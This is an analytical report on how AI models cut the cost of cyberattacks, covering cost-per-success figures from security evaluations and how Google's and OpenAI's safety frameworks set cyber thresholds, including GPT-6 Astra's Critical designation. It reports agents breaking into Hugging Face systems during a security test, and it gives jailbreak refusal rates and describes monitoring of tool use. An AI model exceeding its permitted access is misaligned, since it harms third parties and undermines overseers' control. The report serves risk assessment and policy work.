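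*The falling cost of a hack*, published by Xint, a security company that sells AI-based searches for software flaws, reports a large fall in the cost of finding a flaw. Xint tested whether seven publicly available models could find a serious flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in the models' training data. The best model from eight months earlier ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July, a model found it for $43, and in another test in September, a model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

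| Result | Price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack (Anthropic) | About $100,000 | Model charges for one successful research project |
| Chrome exploit (Paganini) | $2,283 | Model charges for one working exploit |
| Network challenge (Irregular) | About $965 | Model charges per success, including failed runs |
| QuickJS exploit (Digital Watch) | About $30 | One standard attempt |
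| V8 flaw (Xint) | $4.24 | Finding one flaw that the testers knew was there |
| Demonstration of a flaw (Forkast) | $2.83 | Median computing cost of a verified demonstration |

The prices in this table cover different things, so they can't be compared directly. Quantro's median doesn't show how much the most expensive cases cost. If nine demonstrations cost $2.83 each and a tenth costs $300, the median is still $2.83, but the average is about $33. Xint's price excludes the cost of searching code that contains nothing useful and of turning the flaw into an exploit.

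The drop from Xint's $350 to $4.24 is not an 83-fold reduction in the cost of a success, because the $350 did not produce one. The drop from $43 to $4.24 is a tenfold reduction only if both models find the flaw equally reliably. If the September model succeeded in one run out of five, its expected cost per success would be about $21. Xint has an obvious interest in showing that attacks are getting cheaper. Its result is believable as an example, but it concerns only one flaw.

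System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, can also make costs hard to compare. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 plots exploit success against output tokens, the text the model writes. Output tokens can be a small part of the bill, because whoever runs an agent also pays for it to reread its earlier work at almost every step. When OpenAI estimates dollar costs for its models, it simulates their use at standard prices and warns that real costs may vary substantially.

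A run can cost much less if the provider has stored the agent's input from an earlier step. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists the restricted model at $75 per million output tokens and $12.50 per million input tokens, or $1.25 per million for stored input. If an agent takes 200 steps, reading 100,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each, the output costs $15 and the input costs $250 at the full price or $25 at the stored price. Two runs with identical output could therefore cost $265 and $40.

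### Falling prices and rising ability

A fall in cost per success can come from cheaper tokens, from fewer tokens per run or from a higher success rate:

expected cost per success = tokens per run × price per token / success rate

Suppose an old model uses 4 million tokens per run at $5 per million and succeeds 5% of the time, so each success costs $400 on average. A new model costs $10 per million tokens but uses only 2 million per run and succeeds 20% of the time, so each success costs $100. A successful attack now costs a quarter as much, even though the price per token has doubled.

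OpenAI doubled its price per million input tokens from $2.50 for GPT-5.4 to $5 for GPT-5.5. Yet Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more multi-stage attack scenarios at a lower cost per success. If Irregular used list prices and output prices also doubled, the improvement in the model would have more than halved the cost per success at constant prices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the next release was slightly stronger, but its cost per success was similar or slightly higher.

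Irregular assumed that GPT-6 Astra cost the same per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so that a difference in price wouldn't affect the comparison. Astra's successful runs were still substantially cheaper. This comparison leaves out failed runs. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, so the cost per success, including money spent on failed runs, probably fell further than the cost of a successful run alone. OpenAI also describes Astra as significantly more efficient with tokens.

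Prices can also fall without any increase in ability. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini was better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in emails and more than 100 times cheaper. For a task that GPT-4 could already do well enough, most of the saving came from the price. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) argues that the most powerful AI capabilities are getting more expensive because they need more and more computation. Both trends can continue together, with a fixed task getting cheaper each year while attackers who want the newest abilities spend more.

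Researchers could find out which trend explains a result such as Xint's by running the old and new models on the same flaw many times and pricing both at the same rate per token. Irregular recommends publishing token counts with dollar costs, which would let others do this calculation later. The distinction matters because a price cut lowers the cost of attacks that models can already carry out, without enabling them to solve new tasks.

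### Why small targets become worthwhile

Carlini and colleagues use a simple model of a criminal's profit:

profit = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

Without AI, the development cost protects programs with few users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so criminals prefer the popular program. The following example uses invented numbers. The attacker reaches 5% of a program's users and makes $10 from each, and AI makes exploits 20 times cheaper:

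| | Popular program | Small program |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Income from victims | $5 million | $500 |
| Exploit cost without AI | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Profit without AI | $4.9 million | −$4,500 |
| Exploit cost with AI | $5,000 | $250 |
| Profit with AI | $4.995 million | $250 |

R for the exploit is 20 in both cases. This raises the attacker's profit from the popular program by only 2%, but it makes the small program, which was not worth attacking before, slightly profitable to attack. An agent could then repeat the attack against thousands of similar programs. The harm from a given R therefore depends on how many targets are just short of being profitable to attack.

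Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes the same argument about companies. A software firm with 50 employees rarely faces expert attackers, mainly because the few people with the necessary skill have richer targets. If skilled work becomes cheap, the firm loses that protection. Small software projects may also be slow to respond. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they had found in browser extensions, only one developer replied and fixed the problem.

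In 2025, researchers judged attacks on extensions with fewer than 1,000 users to be unprofitable, even at $90 per severe flaw. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for reports of the same general type of flaw, so one in such a small extension was probably worth very little. The researchers expected these attacks to become profitable as models became cheaper. Even a cheaper exploit would lose money, though, if collecting each victim's payment cost more than the payment itself.

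AI can also make an attack both more expensive and more profitable. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million old emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool cost $1.50 and found just over 300, while AI models cost $60 to $100 and could find more than 600. The cost per password rose from half a cent to at least 10 cents, so R was about 0.05 or less. But if each password were worth a dollar, the attacker would still earn roughly $200 more by using AI. People share passwords by email much less now, so these amounts wouldn't apply to a modern company. Still, a criminal might choose AI even when it looks useless on cost alone.

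### An agent's bill and a consultant's fee

Companies pay security consultants to attack their systems, but dividing a consultant's fee by an agent's bill compares the price of a whole service with the cost of one result. For example, if a consultant charges $20,000 and an agent finds a serious flaw for $965, this comparison gives a ratio of about 21.

If the consultant found four serious flaws, the fee was $5,000 per flaw. If half the fee covered planning, the written report, insurance and profit, finding each flaw cost $2,500. Suppose the agent also needed half a day of a specialist's time, costing $1,000, for supervision and checking. That brings the agent's total to $1,965, and R is $2,500 divided by $1,965, or about 1.3.

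Other corrections could raise R. By Irregular's estimate, an experienced practitioner would need several days to find and exploit one of the database flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered. That estimate leaves out failed searches. If only one search in five succeeded, the human baseline would be about five times as high. The same correction applies to Sol, which solved 19 of the 197 challenges it attempted on real systems.

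Rewards for reporting flaws are an equally poor baseline. OpenAI mentions that the V8 flaws in one of its tests were worth $1.5 million in public rewards, but a model that finds them again hasn't done $1.5 million of work, because the test gives it the relevant parts of the code and the broad type of flaw to look for.

RAND's re-test comes closer to a fair comparison because people had attempted the same challenges. Sperisen and colleagues paid less than $20 in model charges for it. To calculate the factor by which AI reduces the monetary cost of an attack, researchers would need the expected cost per success, including wages, for both skilled people and agents on the same targets.

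## What do safety frameworks ask about attackers' costs?

An AI developer's safety framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. For cyberattacks, Google's threshold depends on how much extra harm a model could cause, while OpenAI's thresholds mostly depend on what a model can do. Neither company defines its cyberattack thresholds by the cost-reduction factor R. A threshold based on R could, for example, require stronger safeguards for any model that makes serious attacks ten times cheaper.

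### Google's threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0 of 22 September, places a model at "Cyber uplift level 1" if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote specifies that the comparison is with a baseline without generative AI. Version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) of 17 April, kept both the wording and the baseline.

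A saving in attackers' costs therefore counts only if it leads to more harm. Suppose two models each cut the labour needed for an attack to a tenth. The first helps only gangs that already have as many victims as they can negotiate with, so harm hardly rises. The second helps a group that wanted to shut down a power grid but couldn't afford the specialists. R is 10 in both cases, but only the second model is likely to reach the threshold.

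Google gives no figure for "sufficient" uplift or "severe" harm, so two evaluators could agree on how much harm a model would add and still disagree about whether it has reached the threshold. The cyber threshold also doesn't say who the attacker is, so help for a state agency and help for an amateur both count if they add enough harm. The matching threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers only uplift to "low to medium resourced actors".

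When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, it also considers what other publicly available models can do, which gives it a second baseline. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. In the earlier example, a job needs 40 person-days without AI and 8 with a new model, so R is 5 against the threshold's baseline. If a rival's public model also brings the job down to 8 person-days, R for the release decision is 1. The new model could therefore reach the threshold and still be acceptable to release, even though attacks take much less work than they did before AI.

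Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant harm that falls short of severe. Google set such levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for the risk that a model undermines human control, but not for cyberattacks, though it says it may add more. For now, a model that made ordinary ransomware attacks much cheaper could do considerable damage without reaching any cyber level in the framework. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, but it uses them to flag that a model may soon reach a critical level, not to define a less serious kind of harm.

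Google's main cybersecurity change in version 3.1 was to raise the recommended protection against model theft from level 2 to "2+" on a scale based on RAND's. The new level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google recommends nothing stronger partly because defenders could use AI to automate their work. An attacker's R doesn't include this effect, so even an accurate R wouldn't be enough to estimate the added harm that Google's threshold requires.

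### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches one of them, High, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations.

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

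- With suitable tools, it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

The High threshold is more closely related to attackers' costs because it concerns bottlenecks and scale. But a bottleneck to scaling need not account for a large share of an attack's cost, whereas a bottleneck in the Google DeepMind survey does. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of routine work and five hours from a rare specialist. A gang can easily hire more people for the routine work but has only one specialist, who works 40 hours a week, so it can carry out at most eight attacks a week. If AI replaces the specialist, that limit disappears, but labour per attack falls by only 5%, for an R of 1.05, so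 removing the bottleneck would barely change a calculation of average cost.

The Critical threshold depends on what a model can do unaided, regardless of price. A model that produced the required exploits by itself at $1 million each would meet it, even if human teams could produce them for $50,000 each, which would make R only 0.05. A model that made specialists ten times as fast would still fall short if it needed their direction on every exploit. A model that works without people does let an attacker run more attacks by paying for more computing instead of recruiting, but how many more depends on the price.

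OpenAI includes cost in its criteria for choosing which categories of risk to track. One criterion is that the harmful outcome must be "net new", meaning that it could not be achieved without advanced AI "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example baseline. A large fall in cost can therefore help justify having a cyber category, but OpenAI doesn't say how large a fall would make a particular model High or Critical.

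OpenAI has written more precise thresholds for other risks. For AI that improves AI, a model can reach the Critical level by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. That is an R of 5 for elapsed time. Google includes money in its threshold for automating AI research, which requires a model to do a whole team's work at roughly the same total cost as the team.

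| Threshold | What the model must do | Baseline in the threshold | Cost or time required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI | None given |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks | None given | None given |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Develop exploits or carry out new attacks unaided | None given | None given |
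| OpenAI, Critical in AI self-improvement | Speed up progress between generations of models | Progress in 2024 | One fifth of the time |
| Google, automation of AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | The team itself | About the same total cost |

Both companies could measure the thresholds in the last two rows using their own staff, whose hours and salaries they know. They have no such records for attackers, which may be one reason the cyber thresholds contain no numbers.

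OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SaferAI's ransomware scenario has baseline losses of about $102 million a year, which would have to rise about 2,000-fold to reach $200 billion. No plausible cut in the gangs' labour costs would cause that increase by itself. An AI-enabled attack on a power grid or a widely used cloud service might do that much damage, but the total would depend much more on whether the attack was possible than on whether it cost $1 million or $100,000.

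### Lower barriers to entry

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. It publicly summarises the safety framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and it serves as OpenAI's framework under a Californian law on advanced AI. It describes cyber risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by greatly increasing the impact that attackers can achieve, including through automation and scale.

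This wording is closer to attacker cost, but lowering a barrier to entry is different from lowering the average cost of an attack. If a syndicate's costs fall from $1 million to $100,000, R is 10, but a lone criminal with a $10,000 budget still can't afford the attack. If the cost falls from $15,000 to $9,000, R is only 1.7, but the same criminal can now afford it.

OpenAI divides cyber risk into three tiers in this document. The second and third closely follow the High and Critical thresholds, but the second also specifies that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations", so the evaluator at least knows whose costs to estimate. OpenAI describes the tiers as measurable and says they incorporate risk estimates, but the published descriptions contain no figures for cost, time or probability.

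The definition of severe harm is also much broader here. It includes the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. How one counts incidents matters a great deal when AI makes attacks cheaper. In SaferAI's scenario, a successful ransomware attack does about $0.8 million of damage. If an attacker used AI to carry out 2,000 such attacks, the damage would be $1.6 billion, which would exceed the threshold only if the attacks counted as a single incident.

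### Treating a model as High before proving it

OpenAI began preparing for the High level before it had rated any model High in cybersecurity. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported that the company was planning and testing as though each new model could reach that level. OpenAI cited a capture-the-flag test on which scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

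In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, a label it applied as a precaution. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it couldn't rule that out. The High label therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex removed attackers' bottlenecks, let alone how much it cut their costs.

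Such precautions become more likely as models improve because of how OpenAI interprets its tests. A poor score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but OpenAI doesn't regard a good score as proof that a model has crossed the threshold. Once models solve nearly everything in a test, it can no longer rule anything out, and OpenAI has to rely on harder tests, experts' judgment, or the assumption that the model has crossed the threshold. By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using its internal capture-the-flag test and another test for the High level because they had become too easy.

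### How Astra became Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI based the announcement on several days of internal tests and on experts' assessments, and had reached its conclusion only the night before. It published neither scores nor an estimate of attackers' costs with the announcement.

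OpenAI immediately paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. That pause followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a security test, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved.

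Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework didn't define that standard in advance, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a partial pause was enough. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

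The most direct evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from tests on a widely used browser and an operating system's kernel, or core. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and developed working exploits. Human experts supervised these tests for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. In another test, built from recent browser flaws, the model discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It also solved 10 of 22 challenges based on software similar to OpenAI's own internal systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

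This is strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit serious flaws without human guidance. It is less clear whether it could do so in "many hardened" critical systems. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in the company's test on real systems. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or how well protected they must be. Its decision is defensible as a precaution, but another evaluator could read the same results and conclude that Astra fell just short.

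Later evidence is more relevant to the second condition, which concerns complete attacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) reports the Zero Energy tests described earlier, in which Astra reached the goal in every completed run. The network's design had been through a security review, but no security team was defending the network.

### What followed at release

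Both frameworks define their thresholds for a model without safeguards, so a developer can still sell a model that reaches Critical. At release, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In November it added a specialised model for finding and fixing flaws, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents as part of the same effort to help defenders. OpenAI also added a system that monitors the model whenever it uses tools and can stop unauthorised actions.

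Safeguards can raise an attacker's costs again. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request were independent, an attacker would need about 12 requests on average to get one answer from Astra and 2.4 from Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from refusals and OpenAI can ban the account. These figures also exclude the other protections. The R that matters to the public is the one left after all these obstacles, but OpenAI published no estimate of it when it announced the decision.

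### The cost figures in the system card

The OpenAI system card contains one direct comparison of monetary cost in its cyber assessment, an estimate by Irregular. At identical prices per token, a successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. R is therefore about 3, but the baseline is the previous model. The same threefold reduction could mean very different things for an attacker who would otherwise pay people:

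| | Cost with people | Cost with Sol | Cost with Astra | R for Astra against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | $50,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | 50 |
| Example B | $50,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | 0.5 |

The costs in both examples are invented. In the first, an attacker already had good reason to use Sol. In the second, even Astra costs twice as much as hiring people. Irregular's figure is compatible with both, so we can't tell from it whether Astra removed a bottleneck, or how much harm it added compared with a world without AI.

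A test of reverse engineering, in which a model works out how a program functions without seeing its source code, suggests a larger improvement. With four attempts per challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol solved 68.7%. Astra wrote about a quarter as many tokens as Sol, so Sol used nearly six times as many output tokens per solved challenge. This again compares two models, and it excludes the tokens they read.

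The system card also reports that, in the expert-led tests, the model worked for 12 hours on the operating system and 41 hours on the browser. These are elapsed times, and the model could use up to 64 subagents, copies that work on parts of a task in parallel. If all 64 had run throughout the 12 hours, they would have done 768 hours of work. OpenAI doesn't report the price of these runs or estimate how long human specialists would have needed, so the times can't be used to calculate R for labour, money or elapsed time.

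OpenAI compares test results with human performance more directly in biology than in cyber. On a virology test, for example, it set an "indicative threshold" of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored about 56%. Astra exceeded such thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and the company treated it as High in biology as a precaution. These comparisons measure accuracy, not savings in cost. The cyber assessment has no comparable thresholds, so a reader can't tell how much worse Astra would have had to perform for OpenAI to rate it High instead of Critical.

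OpenAI based the Critical designation on the exploits that Astra developed, its test scores and expert judgment. OpenAI didn't cite a reduction in attackers' costs compared with working without AI, and its cyber assessment contains no figure for one. The Critical threshold doesn't mention cost either. The decision therefore doesn't support a claim that Astra makes attacks ten or a hundred times cheaper.

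The Preparedness Framework's categories may change. In August, OpenAI said that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and to reflect what future models can do, but it didn't mention adding a measure of attackers' costs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has a section on tests that inform the Critical assessment in cybersecurity.

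## How much weight should a cost figure carry in a threshold decision?

A developer or regulator who wanted to include attackers' costs in a cyber threshold would need to specify a baseline and a way to treat uncertainty, as well as a number such as a tenfold reduction. The same measurements can put a model above or below the threshold depending on those two choices.

### A ratio or an amount

The effect of a tenfold fall in cost depends on the starting cost. On RAND's scale, OC4 institutions have budgets of up to $10 million and OC3 syndicates up to $1 million, so a fall from $10 million to $1 million lets a syndicate afford the attack. A fall from $1,000 to $100 adds no new tier of attacker, because an OC1 amateur could already pay $1,000, but the amateur can now pay for ten attacks instead of one.

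*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A cost threshold could also be absolute, for example that an attacker must not be able to shut down a regional power grid for less than $1 million.

A fixed limit of $1 million on the cost of an attack can give odd results. A model that saves 5% on a $1.04 million attack takes it below the limit, while a model that cuts the cost of another attack from $100 million to $2 million does not. Dollar amounts are also harder to measure than ratios, because a wrong day rate distorts the amounts but largely cancels out of the ratio when nearly all the cost is labour.

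A limit based on what a weaker attacker can afford also misses savings by groups that could already pay for an attack. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though they may be able to do the most harm.

It therefore makes sense to name the attack and the attacker, state the cost with AI, and report R next to it. Readers can then see who can now afford the attack and how much of the change is due to AI.

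### Small steps that add up

Small cost reductions from one model to the next multiply. Suppose a developer acts only when a model cuts attackers' costs by a factor of at least 2 compared with the previous model. Five successive models that each cut costs by a factor of 1.6 would never trigger the rule, although together they would cut costs by a factor of about 10.5.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep" for this, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to a frog in slowly heating water. Developers have not agreed on a baseline. In 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic compared its models before safeguards with a fixed baseline from 2023, while Meta counted only outcomes that could not be achieved with existing tools, including other companies' leading models.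 *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* adds that developers don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

There are reasonable arguments for a moving baseline. If anyone can download an equally capable model that is just as cheap to use, withholding a new one deprives legitimate users without raising attackers' costs. A fixed standard could also hold back a careful developer while less careful ones continue to release models. European transport regulation has a similar principle, which requires that a new system add no more risk than the state of the art. But that principle works best when existing systems are acceptably safe, and an AI developer's baseline may be whatever a less careful competitor has just released.

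GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions that let companies weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that the concept of marginal risk justifies unacceptable risk-taking. Simple arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of releasing a model that makes a particular attack affordable. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%, and if one developer drops out, it is still 96%. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, although together they make such a release almost certain.

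Google uses a baseline without generative AI for the threshold and a current baseline for the release decision. This is a sensible compromise, because the first baseline shows the cumulative cost reduction even when no single release changes much.

Multiplying the reductions from successive models is a poor substitute for measuring against the fixed baseline. If each of the five estimates is 10% too high, their product is 61% too high. It is safer to test each new model on tasks that people have already attempted without AI, as RAND did when it gave agents the challenges from its trial.

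### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Suppose the threshold is an R of 10, and researchers estimate a new model's R at 4, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 12. If the logarithm of R follows a bell curve that fits this range, the true R has about a 9% chance of exceeding 10.

| Decision rule | What it compares | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 4 with 10 | No new safeguards |
| Upper end of the range | 12 with 10 | New safeguards |
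| Expected loss | The likely cost of each error | Depends on how bad each error is |

Acting on the central estimate is simple, but it makes no distinction between a range of 1.5 to 12 and a range of 3.5 to 4.5. Acting on the upper end is more cautious and encourages better measurement, since a narrower range might clear the model. However, it would restrict a model with an estimate of 2 and a range of 0.3 to 13, while clearing one with an estimate of 8 and a range of 7 to 9. It also gives developers a reason to report ranges that are too narrow.

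The expected-loss rule weighs the two possible errors. If p is the chance that R exceeds the threshold, new safeguards are worthwhile when

p × loss from missing a dangerous model > (1 − p) × loss from unnecessary safeguards

Suppose there is a 9% chance that the model is above the threshold, that missing this would cost society $2 billion, and that unnecessary safeguards would cost $100 million. The expected loss is $180 million without new safeguards (9% of $2 billion) and $91 million with them (91% of $100 million), so the developer should add them even though the model is probably below the threshold. At the same 9% chance, adding safeguards makes sense whenever a miss would cost more than about ten times as much as unnecessary safeguards.

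The developer could also restrict access for three months while researchers collect better data. If that costs $25 million and the new data settle the question, the expected loss is only about $23 million. A temporary restriction is often the best response to a wide range, as long as someone does the research.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious or irreversible. The Dutch nuclear industry, for example, allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100.

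The expected-loss rule's weakness is that the losses are guesses too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions this uncertain and presents an alternative, robust decision making, in which analysts test each option against many plausible futures. Here they might try R values of 1.5, 4 and 12 and look for an option that does tolerably well at all three. A temporary restriction might again be a good choice, since it does little harm if R is 1.5 and limits the damage if R is 12.

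A rule can also require strong evidence of danger before it triggers anything. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate on The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range, is distinguishable from zero, meaning that its lower confidence bound is above zero. This is meant to keep the decision from depending on one lucky run. But with their statistical method, a single success in any number of runs puts the bound above zero. One success in ten runs gives a bound of 0.25%. If the rule required a bound above 5%, a model would need three successes in ten to trigger it.

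Leading models have since completed harder ranges, so this step no longer separates them. Anterola and colleagues also propose higher steps for finding flaws and for attacking hardened targets, both without human help.

### Replacing capability with expected harm

A threshold at an R of 10 treats models at 9.9 and 10.1 differently, although they would do almost the same harm. One alternative is to limit expected harm directly. Similarly, American aviation guidance limits the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" for AI that limits how much expected harm each component of a system may contribute.

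Koessler and colleagues argue that such limits let developers measure cyber and biological risks in the same unit, so they can direct their safety effort where it prevents the most harm. They also argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that an inconvenient result is acceptable.

A shared measure could also reduce differences between companies. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, but Anthropic's framework no longer contained a cyber threshold.

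The main objection to relying on a cost figure is that the estimates are too uncertain, but even an exact value of R, the factor by which AI cuts attackers' costs, would not determine the harm, because attackers could use the savings in different ways. Suppose the number of attacks grows in proportion to R^e, while the success rate and the damage per success stay the same. If baseline harm is $100 million a year and R is 4, the added harm is nothing when e is 0, $100 million when e is 0.5 and $300 million when e is 1. A gang that is already negotiating as many ransoms as it can would have an e near 0, but nobody has measured e for attackers in general.

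Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to worldwide harm from cybercrime. They start from a baseline of $500 billion, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Scaling their estimate across that range gives about $14 billion to $136 billion. Even the low end is far above the $1 billion reference value they use for comparison.

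However, this is partly because the limit is so low. On a baseline of $500 billion, a 0.2% rise in harm reaches the $1 billion limit, and many ordinary office tools might help criminals that much. The limit comes from a Californian law, where it applies to a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up many small crimes over a year. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and say their assumptions about what AI changes are illustrative.

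Expected harm also doesn't show how losses are distributed. A thousand thefts a year of $1 million each and a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster both come to $1 billion a year. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total when rare, extreme losses matter, and they recommend modelling those separately. They estimate the probability of each step in an attack instead of its cost because cost combines time, money and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one another. But they consider the two approaches complementary and concede that cost may give a simpler notion of uplift.

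Koessler and colleagues recommend using estimates of harm mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then relying primarily on those thresholds. This seems right for now, because researchers can debate a poor estimate before anyone knows which model it will affect, whereas people making an estimate just before a release are under commercial pressure.

### Safeguards and defenders

Suppose an unrestricted model cuts the cost of a job from $100,000 to $10,000, but refusals and banned accounts add $15,000 for anyone using the commercial version. The attacker then pays $25,000, and R falls from 10 to 4.

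The gross figure of 10 is the right one for deciding whether a model needs safeguards at all, because someone who steals the model pays only $10,000. The net figure of 4 is more relevant to a release decision, but it may not last. If somebody publishes a reliable way around the restrictions, most of the extra $15,000 disappears for every attacker. Attackers can also use another model. If a downloadable one can carry out the same attack for $20,000, the attack costs $20,000 however strict the new model's safeguards are.

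Anterola and colleagues account for how a model is released by multiplying the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for a downloadable model. To keep the adjusted harm below $1 billion, restricted access would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They treat this as a target for auditors, who would need to know how often identity checks fail and attackers evade monitoring. It isn't evidence that any existing access programme meets the target.

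Defenders also gain from AI, but both the $67.9 billion estimate and R leave out this effect. About 73% of the estimate comes from phishing and other common crimes by less skilled attackers, where Anterola and colleagues believe AI defences are most mature. If defenders prevented three quarters of this part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. If they prevented all of it, $18.25 billion would remain.

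A developer that ignores the benefits to defenders could restrict a model that makes most people safer. But an attacker can use a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital may take months to install the resulting fixes. Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets the threshold should take benefits into account. If a developer also counts them when deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, it counts the same benefits twice against the same risk.

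### Words or numbers

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) deliberately express their threshold in words, as "unacceptable" cyber risk. They argue that nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably, and that comparing test scores with such a threshold would suggest a rigour the field doesn't have.

Limits on risk also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues warn. A company could reduce R simply by choosing a lower baseline. If an exploit costs $5,000 with AI, the published baselines of about $30,000 for labour and $100,000 for a purchase give R values of 6 and 20, which fall on either side of a threshold of 10.

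But stating the threshold in words doesn't remove this freedom. A developer who decides that an R of 6 isn't "significant" has still chosen a baseline and a limit, and outsiders can't see either one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that the phrase "meaningful uplift", used about biological weapons, is too vague to enforce consistently.

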